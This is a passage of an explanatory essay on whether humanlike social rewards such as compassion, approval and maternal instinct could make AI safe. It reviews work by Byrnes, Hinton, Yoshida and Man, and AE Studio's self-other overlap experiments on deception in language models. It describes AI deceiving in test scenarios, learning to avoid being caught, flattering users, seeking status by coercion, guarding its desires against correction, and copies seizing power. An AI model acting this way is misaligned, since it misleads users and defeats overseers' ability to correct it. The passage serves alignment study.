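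Byrnes is more hopeful about a reward function written in more or less readable Python code. He told Shapira that he wants a method that would keep working as AI became more powerful, and he accepts that the AI's model of the world will be hard to read in any case. Readable code would make some faults easier to find. But a line such as `detects_person()` would probably call a learned network, which would have its own edge cases. Animals' innate rewards have edge cases too, as the lonely mice in the cloth-lined tunnel showed. Byrnes therefore needs the program to be hard to exploit as well as easy to read.

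His other objection, that a reward model scores actions without access to the motives behind them, would apply even if the model scored every visible action correctly. To reward the AI for reporting its motives honestly, developers would have to check its reports against its intentions, and they have no reliable way to do that.

A reward model could in principle score the AI's internal activity as well as its behaviour. This would be closer to human social rewards, which Byrnes thinks respond to thoughts. But if training rewards signs of good motives, the AI may learn to produce those signs without having the motives. Developers could stop updating the system that interprets the AI's thoughts, much as Byrnes's compassion circuit pauses its predictor's learning. But the AI's way of thinking would continue to change, so that system might gradually become inaccurate.

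### Inferring rewards from the brain

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, object to inferring the reward function from either behaviour or ratings. What people do depends on their beliefs as well as their values, so someone who drinks from a poisoned glass may believe that it contains water. They argue that nobody can work out the reward function from behaviour without separately knowing how people form beliefs. They also say that RLHF does little more than replace the reward function with human raters, and that asking people about their preferences doesn't solve the problem because self-reports are unreliable.

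This is a fair objection to using RLHF to find innate rewards, but it is too strong as an objection to all learning from people. Researchers can often find out what someone believes, for instance by labelling the glass and seeing whether the person still drinks. Developers can also use RLHF to build a useful system without learning why the raters prefer its outputs.

Sennesh and Ramstead propose that an AI should model how feelings arise from the state of the body. They suggest that pleasant and unpleasant feelings evolved from taxis, the movement of simple animals towards useful things and away from harmful ones. Some sensory neurons seem to respond to relative change, which gives a simple rule for reward:

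r(t) ≈ d/dt log(concentration).

If the concentration of an attractive chemical doubles from 10 to 20 units, the total signal is log 2, or about 0.69. A rise from 100 to 200 units gives the same signal. An animal that keeps moving in directions where r is positive will climb towards the source.

Sennesh and Ramstead recommend starting with the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose complete wiring diagram biologists already have. The worm can connect cues from different senses, but they say it doesn't learn to associate them over time. Its movements therefore reflect what it senses now, with little influence from learned predictions of later reward. This makes innate reward easier to isolate in the worm than in a mouse or a person, where researchers would somehow have to switch off everything already learned and prevent further learning. However, the worm's attraction to chemicals is very different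 from compassion.

Brain recordings in mammals also reflect both innate reward and learning. Many researchers think dopamine neurons signal a prediction error, r + V(after) − V(before), where r is the innate reward and V is the learned value of a situation. Suppose a thirsty monkey gets juice worth 1 point shortly after a light comes on. At first V is 0, so the juice produces a signal of 1. Once the monkey has learned that the light predicts juice, the light raises V from 0 to 1 and produces the signal instead. When the juice arrives, V falls back to 0, and the signal is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A researcher who saw only the later recordings might conclude that the light was innately rewarding and the juice was not.

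This formula has the same form as potential shaping, with V in place of Φ and γ set to 1. The dopamine signal is therefore a shaped version of the innate reward, and has the same ambiguity that limits comparisons between episodes. To recover r, researchers would have to measure V separately, record the dopamine signal before the animal had learned anything, or trace it back to the cells that supply the innate part.

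That last method has an important advantage over inference from behaviour, because researchers can switch the cells on and see what the animal learns. If an animal repeats whatever it was doing when certain cells became active, their activity works as a reward, regardless of the animal's other biases. This helps with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed-sign problem, since researchers no longer have to infer the reward from behaviour alone. The chamber tests on lonely mice were a simple version of this experiment.

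Researchers could then fit a short program to such cells by recording them in many situations, proposing a rule for when they fire, and testing the rule in new situations. For Ruth and Omar, the useful recordings would be from moments when a stranger recovered without noticing who had helped, because a relief circuit should respond then and an approval circuit should not. But researchers can rarely record from single cells deep in the human brain, and a scanner averages the activity of many cells. Much of the detail would have to come from animals, with scans and occasional electrode recordings to check whether people have similar circuits.

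Even with a perfect recording, a developer could go wrong by using the activity of people's pleasure cells as an AI's reward, because the AI would then have a reason to stimulate those cells by any available means. Byrnes gave Shapira a similar example, in which an AI rewarded for human happiness locks someone up on a heroin drip. If the developer instead copied the rule that makes one person's relief rewarding to another, the AI's reward would depend on how it believed that person felt and on whether it regarded them as a friend.

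## Whether an AI given humanlike social rewards would be safe

Suppose researchers found the rules that make one person's relief or approval rewarding to another, and a company built them into an AI. The AI would probably be kind some of the time, since people with these rewards are. But they also treat each other badly, and the AI could be far more powerful than any person.

### Proposals to build in social motives

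In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. The mammalian values, which humans share with other mammals, include attachment, playfulness, anger and anxiety. Sarma and Hay suggest that an AI start with these values as a rough guess at what people want, then refine the guess by observing people. A better first guess would let the AI learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

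Their example is a household robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious, doesn't know that the family loves it, and serves it for dinner. A robot that already assumed that mammals become attached to each other might not make this mistake. But the proposal uses the same list as a theory of what people want and as a set of motives for the robot. The theory should include anger and territoriality, because people have both, but the robot's motives should probably leave them out.

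Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a better-known proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He wants companies to give AI "maternal instincts", because the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. According to *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025), he argued that any smart AI agent will soon want to stay alive and gain control, so people shouldn't expect to dominate it.

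Hinton has since repeated the idea several times. In December 2025 he said that babies can control their mothers only because evolution built so much into the mother, according to TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* (2025). In Toronto in 2026 he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" and argued that only AIs of this kind could protect people from rogue AIs, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*.

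At a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton considered an AI that could rewrite its own code. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he said a tired mother may want to sleep while her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. He concluded that developers should design an AI that wouldn't want to delete its concern for people. Hinton doesn't specify the drive in any of these remarks, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligent system put human safety first.

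Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied on LinkedIn that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI". The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that LeCun's AI can act only to achieve the goals it is given, within built-in guardrails. These include empathy, subservience to humans, and many low-level rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. An engineer can write the knife rule with a few sensors and a minimum distance, but LeCun's proposal also needs a program for empathy, which nobody knows how to write.

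Byrnes wants to find that program and adapt it for brain-like AGI, presumably without the parts that make an enemy's pain rewarding. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he says that if developers use reinforcement learning at all, the rewards must depend partly on what the AI is thinking. He doesn't think this is enough, because a curiosity reward also depends on the AI's thoughts, and he expects it to make an AI more dangerous.

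### Simulated agents that share a partner's hunger

Researchers have built a crude sympathy reward in small simulations. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, took their idea from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Their simplest simulation has two agents, an owner with food and a partner without any. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low. The owner can eat to restore its own energy or pass food to restore the partner's. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

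Yoshida and Man use a rule that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2011, in which reward is progress towards a healthy state. If D measures how far the agents are from that state, the owner's reward is proportional to

D(before) − D(after), where D = D_owner + w × D_partner.

The weight w determines how much the partner's hunger counts as the owner's own. Yoshida and Man tested owners with w = 0 and w = 0.5, and at each weight only some owners could see the partner's energy. Over 20 runs of each version, only owners with w = 0.5 kept both agents alive for long. Owners that could see the partner's energy but had w = 0 hardly ever passed food.

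Whether an agent gets more immediate reward from passing food than from eating it depends on w, the weight it gives to its partner's D. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a version in which an agent's D is about 3.00 when its energy is low and 0.05 when it is high. Suppose the food's owner has high energy and its partner has low energy. Passing the food reduces the partner's D by about 2.94, but the owner, which hasn't eaten, has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, which raises its own D by 0.29 on average. With w = 0.5, the immediate reward for passing is 1.47 − 0.29 = 1.18. With w = 0 it is −0.29, so eating is better. If we ignore later steps, passing is better whenever w is above 0.1.

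The design therefore made the main result almost certain, because an owner with w = 0 can only lose by sharing. A test in which both agents could move around a field is more informative. In that test, an injured agent couldn't move until the other fed it, so even a selfish agent might have had a reason to keep its partner alive, but agents without the coupling still didn't learn to help.

In these tests, the simulator gave the owner its partner's exact hunger level. In the 2025 follow-up, the owner instead saw its partner's "expression", a list of five numbers generated from the partner's energy by the same fixed rule for both agents. The owner learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied the same decoder to its partner's. This resembles Byrnes's proposal that a predictor trained on one's own feelings can indicate someone else's. The table shows how long both agents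 survived, on average, when the owner had to carry food along a row of five positions.

| How the partner's decoded hunger affects the owner | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| The owner only observes it | 342 steps | 295 steps |
| It adds to the owner's own drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Results varied widely between runs. Yoshida and Man didn't expect an untrained decoder to help as much as it did, and they suggest more experiments are needed to explain why.

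These agents support the claim that knowing about another's need isn't enough to make a learner help. They also show how short a sympathy reward can be when someone supplies the parts it depends on. But each owner has only one partner, who is never an enemy, and w is fixed. In Byrnes's compassion program, the setting that corresponds to w can become negative, and nobody knows the full rule that controls it.

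### Training a language model to represent others like itself

Researchers at the company AE Studio tried to produce something like empathy in language models without a reward. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, start from evidence that unusually altruistic people's brains respond more similarly to their own distress and to other people's. They fed a model pairs of sentences that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. Training then reduced the average squared difference between the activity the two sentences produced in one layer:

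loss = mean of (a_self − a_other)².

In the test scenario, the model shares a house with Bob. One room contains a cheap item and the other an expensive one, which they both want. Bob asks where the expensive item is, and Carauleanu and colleagues count sending him to the cheap one as deception. They trained each model five times and tested each result on 250 examples. They also tried two new scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room, in which the untrained models deceived almost every time.

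| Percentage of deceptive answers | Mistral (7 billion weights) | Gemma (27 billion) | CalmeRys (78 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar story, before training | 73.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar story, with a request to be honest | 73.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar story, after training | 17.3 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Treasure hunt, after training | 99.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Escape room, after training | 59.2 | 6.6 | 0.5 |

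The models lost little general ability. On a standard test, Mistral's score barely changed, while Gemma's fell from 8.81 to 8.40 and CalmeRys's from 8.96 to 8.5. All three still usually predicted correctly where Bob would think an object was, so they hadn't simply stopped distinguishing themselves from him.

The reductions are large, but the training sentences nearly give the model the answer. The training makes its processing of "suggest a room to Bob" resemble "suggest a room to yourself", and a model whose goal is to get the expensive item would send itself to the right room. The "honest" answer also helps a burglar, so the test doesn't measure kindness. Mistral failed on the treasure hunt, so the effect doesn't always carry over to a new story, although the larger models did much better.

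It is also unclear how much of the drop in deception overlap explains. Gemma became far less deceptive, but the average difference between its self and other activity didn't fall across the layers where Carauleanu and colleagues first measured it. They found a decrease only when they measured the attention layers instead. An earlier abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives different figures for Mistral, whose deception fell from 95.2% to 15.9%. The figures may differ because the test was worded differently.

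Carauleanu and colleagues ran a second experiment in a simple game, where a blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal and a red agent follows the blue one. A blue agent trained with a reward for luring the red one to the wrong landmark behaved much more honestly after overlap training, even though it still earned reward for deception. With at least 500 episodes, average overlap also distinguished honest from deceptive agents perfectly.

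In this game, though, "self" means that the red agent is out of sight and "other" means that it is in view. An agent that completely ignored the red agent would therefore have perfect overlap. It would head straight for the goal and deceive nobody, but it wouldn't care what happened to the red agent. Too much overlap can also make an assistant less useful, for example if it makes itself a sandwich when a user asks for one. Carauleanu and colleagues added a training term to preserve the agent's existing behaviour in the game, and they expect language models to need something similar.

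No other laboratory seems to have published a replication attempt. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticises the method as mainly intuitive and notes that it depends on correctly locating the model's representations of itself and others. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that they used simplified stories and still need to test models that hide their aims over long periods.

### Whom the AI would care about

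Human sympathy depends on who is suffering. In Byrnes's compassion program, a friend's pain is unpleasant and an enemy's is rewarding, and people can avoid the unpleasant feeling by deciding that the sufferer doesn't count. An AI with an exact copy of this circuit might treat a critic, a rival company or a country as an enemy.

A developer could change the circuit so that the bond with a human never falls below some positive value:

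```
bond = max(friend_or_enemy(thought), 0.3)
```

This would remove the reward for an enemy's suffering. The AI could still decide that someone isn't suffering or isn't a person, and it would still need a way to choose what to do when helping one person harms another. Hinton's proposal also requires an AI that regards all eight billion people as its children, and a mother's devotion to one baby doesn't determine how she should treat everyone else.

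Byrnes gives a hopeful example of how far human sympathy extends. He imagines an all-powerful being offering him a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a planet of peaceful aliens. The aliens don't have faces, he will never meet them, and nobody will ever know what he did. He says he would still refuse, because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant in itself. An AI that loses reward only when someone catches it would not have that reason to refuse.

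In reply, a commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* points out that for most of history people showed little compassion for suffering right in front of them. Almost nobody objected to slavery before the 18th century, though many people saw slaves every day, and few today object to eating meat. The commenter thinks much of the morality that matters for alignment comes from culture and reasoning, which can extend people's initial sympathies until they feel strongly about new causes.

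If so, the innate rewards aren't enough to make an AI good, but they may still be necessary. People who argued against slavery were addressing listeners who could already feel sympathy for someone, and the same arguments might have had no effect on listeners who couldn't.

How we treat animals is a natural comparison for how an AI more intelligent than people might treat us. LeCun is encouraged that parental instincts also lead humans to protect helpless and cute creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. Hinton made the opposite point in Tenerife, saying that people give chickens no rights because they think themselves cleverer. An AI with human instincts might treat some people as pets and others as livestock.

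### Flattery and the search for status

The wish for approval can make people tell others what they want to hear. Suppose a user asks an AI about a bad business plan. Praise would please the user now (a feeling of +0.6) and criticism would annoy them (−0.4). If the AI praises the plan, the user will later lose money (−0.8), and if it criticises the plan, the user will later be grateful (+0.8). With a bond of 0.5 and stakes of 1, the compassion program gives

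praise: 0.3 − 0.4q, and criticism: −0.2 + 0.4q,

where q is the chance that the AI later sees or thinks about what happened. Criticism earns more only if q is above about 63%. A chatbot that never meets the user again, and never thinks about them, would learn to flatter.

Byrnes's kind of reward could help here because it responds to thoughts. If the AI imagines the user's loss while choosing its answer, imagining it is unpleasant immediately, whether or not they ever meet again. But people with the same circuit often avoid such thoughts when it is easier to seek praise, and an AI could learn to do that too.

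Byrnes connects the wish for approval with status-seeking. A person who wants status usually has to earn it from people who can withhold it, but a powerful AI might have easier ways to get it. Byrnes warns that an AI rewarded for human feedback could kidnap people's families to force them to praise it, and that one rewarded for signs of happiness could alter people to make them show more of those signs. Forced praise might feel empty to an AI with human instincts, since the compassion program responds to how people seem to feel, not to what they say. The AI would then have a reason to make people sincerely admire it, which it could do by serving them well or by controlling what they learn.

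### Ordinary drives and unusual power

People with ordinary drives can commit atrocities. As far as anyone can tell, most of those who took part in history's massacres were not psychopaths and could love their families. They obeyed orders, feared outsiders or wanted their comrades' respect, and wanting respect is part of how social reward normally works.

Defenders of humanlike rewards can reply that most people, most of the time, don't kill or rob each other, and that an AI with no social rewards could be much worse. That is a reason to prefer humanlike social rewards to none. But people's restraint may also depend on living among others of similar strength who can resist them, and a superintelligent AI might not face such resistance.

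Copying makes the difference between AIs and people larger, because every copy has the same flaws. Suppose that one in 100 people with normal drives would seize absolute power if they could. Among 1,000 people, about ten would try and the other 990 could oppose them. If a company runs 1,000 copies of one AI, and that AI has a 1% chance of having the same flaw, there is a 99% chance that no copy tries and a 1% chance that all of them do, leaving none to oppose them. Using AIs with different rewards and training would reduce this risk, but a mistake in a compassion circuit they share could still affect all of them.

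### A mind without a body, a childhood or equals

Social rewards evolved in animals that understand one another partly because they are alike. In Yoshida and Man's follow-up, the owner could read its partner's hunger only because the same rule produced both agents' expressions. An AI in a data centre has no face or stomach, so a decoder trained on its own states might not work on people, and engineers would need to train it on human data. A reward built on that decoder would have many of the weaknesses of a learned reward model.

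Byrnes's circuit also depends on encounters with real people to train its person signal. An AI trained on text, or among copies of itself, might learn to apply that signal to the wrong things. Engineers could give it years among people, but they can't be sure which parts of a human childhood matter.

The maternal version has a similar problem. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that many women don't bond with their babies at once and that the bond often develops over time. Hinton acknowledges that mothers respond to social pressure as well as instinct. An innate reward can still work by making someone learn to love a particular child, but an engineer would then have to reproduce the months of care as well as the reward. The mouse experiments are another reason for caution, because the same brain can attack pups or care for them depending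 on its hormones and whether the mouse has mated.

Parental care has an advantage over sympathy between friends because it evolved for relationships between very unequal partners and doesn't depend on the baby being able to return a favour. But human parents expect their children to eventually make their own decisions. BetaKit reports that a slide in Hinton's Toronto talk described people realising "their full but rather limited potential" under an AI's care. An AI that always saw people as babies might keep them safe but refuse to let them run their own lives.

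### Shaping desires too much or too little

Even a well-chosen reward function has mistakes, and an AI can learn to exploit them. Byrnes says that a brain-like AGI would have two learning processes. One updates its beliefs, for example that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other updates its desires, so that it wants to repeat an activity it found pleasant. The second process gradually makes the AGI's desires match its reward function. If the reward function gives a high score to something terrible, the AGI will eventually want it. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, and he considers it the main reason a powerful AI would exploit errors in its reward.

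A simple version of the rule is

V ← V + 0.1 × (r − V),

where V is how much the AGI wants to do something and r is the reward it gets. Suppose it starts with a strong dislike of lying, V = −1, and every undetected lie earns a reward of +1. After six such lies, V is about −0.06. After the seventh it is positive, and the AGI wants to lie.

Freezing the AGI's desires while V is still −1, but letting it keep learning about the world, would prevent it from ever learning to enjoy lying. It would also prevent the AGI from correcting a desire that was slightly wrong. If its dislike of lying extended to surprise parties, it would always refuse to help plan one, no matter how happy the parties made people. Byrnes calls this under-sculpting.

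He thinks its minor danger is that the result depends on when the updates stop, and therefore on accidents of training that nobody can predict. He thinks its serious danger is that the ideas behind the AGI's desires will change as it learns more. Suppose developers locate its concept of "human flourishing" and make that concept permanently desirable. The AGI will later face situations that fit some parts of the concept and not others, such as whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. New technology could produce much stranger cases.

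People judge whether a concept like "human flourishing" fits a new situation partly by imagining the situation and noticing how they feel, so their innate social rewards keep guiding how they use the concept. Byrnes thinks this misleads people about AI, because it makes the concept seem to apply sensibly to any situation. An AGI without human social rewards would lack this guide and might make mistakes that look absurd to us.

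Stopping early also doesn't help if the AGI learns the wrong lesson first. Byrnes expects it to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people react visibly to a lie only when they notice it. He considers the two ideas about equally complicated, since both require knowing what other people believe.

Human social instincts may avoid part of the dilemma by stopping some updates and allowing others. On Byrnes's theory, the brain learns to recognise thoughts about people mainly when people are present and doesn't unlearn this when they are absent, so people can feel bad about harming an absent friend even though nothing they can see punishes them. A designer could try this too, but would have to decide which updates to stop. Byrnes offers no solution and calls the choice between over- and under-sculpting "pick your poison".

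An AGI could also protect its desires from change. Byrnes considers this a strong default for any AGI with long-term aims. Similarly, a person campaigning against nuclear weapons wouldn't take a drug that made them content with the world as it is. This supports Hinton's view that a caring AI would keep its concern for people. But an AGI with slightly wrong desires would have the same reason to keep those, so its desires would need to be right before it became able to protect them. A sympathy reward that made human suffering painful to the AGI could also give it a reason to remove the reward, unless it had already learned to value the people involved.

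### What carries over to language models

Language models first learn by predicting human text, so they learn a great deal about feelings without any innate social reward. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored above typical human levels on a test of which emotions people feel in different situations, and recognised emotions in images about as well as people do. Such knowledge didn't lead Yoshida and Man's agents to help. A language model may still help because it has learned to imitate people who do, but it has also learned from the words of cruel people.

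Some of the engineering is also easier for a chatbot. A brain needs innate detectors to find other people, but a chatbot's developers already label each turn of a conversation as the assistant's or the user's. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest using those labels to mark self and other in future overlap training, which might affect more of the model's behaviour than training on stories about burglars does.

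Byrnes's dilemma applies less neatly to language models because it concerns desires. He can want to visit Paris for years without ever going, and he expects such a desire to be a distinct part of a brain-like AGI. It is harder to separate what a language model wants from how it tends to behave. Developers who use RLHF usually penalise large changes in behaviour. Byrnes considers this different from limiting changes in desires, and he expects powerful AGI to need new strategies that such a penalty would discourage.

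The commenter who raised slavery thinks language models may already do what Byrnes fears an AGI couldn't. Claude, Anthropic's model, can reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral problems, using intuitions from human text and later training on written principles. The commenter grants that these intuitions might be defective compared with human ones but sees no clear reason why they couldn't be good enough.

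Byrnes anticipates part of this reply, saying that even strange science-fiction cases are familiar to a language model because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. The real future could differ from today's world as much as today's world differs from ancient Egypt. A model's good answers to invented cases are therefore encouraging evidence about its present moral knowledge, but weaker evidence about how it would judge a world transformed by its own inventions. If more of a model's abilities come from later reinforcement learning, the kindness it learned by imitation will also have to persist through training that sometimes rewards unkind strategies more.
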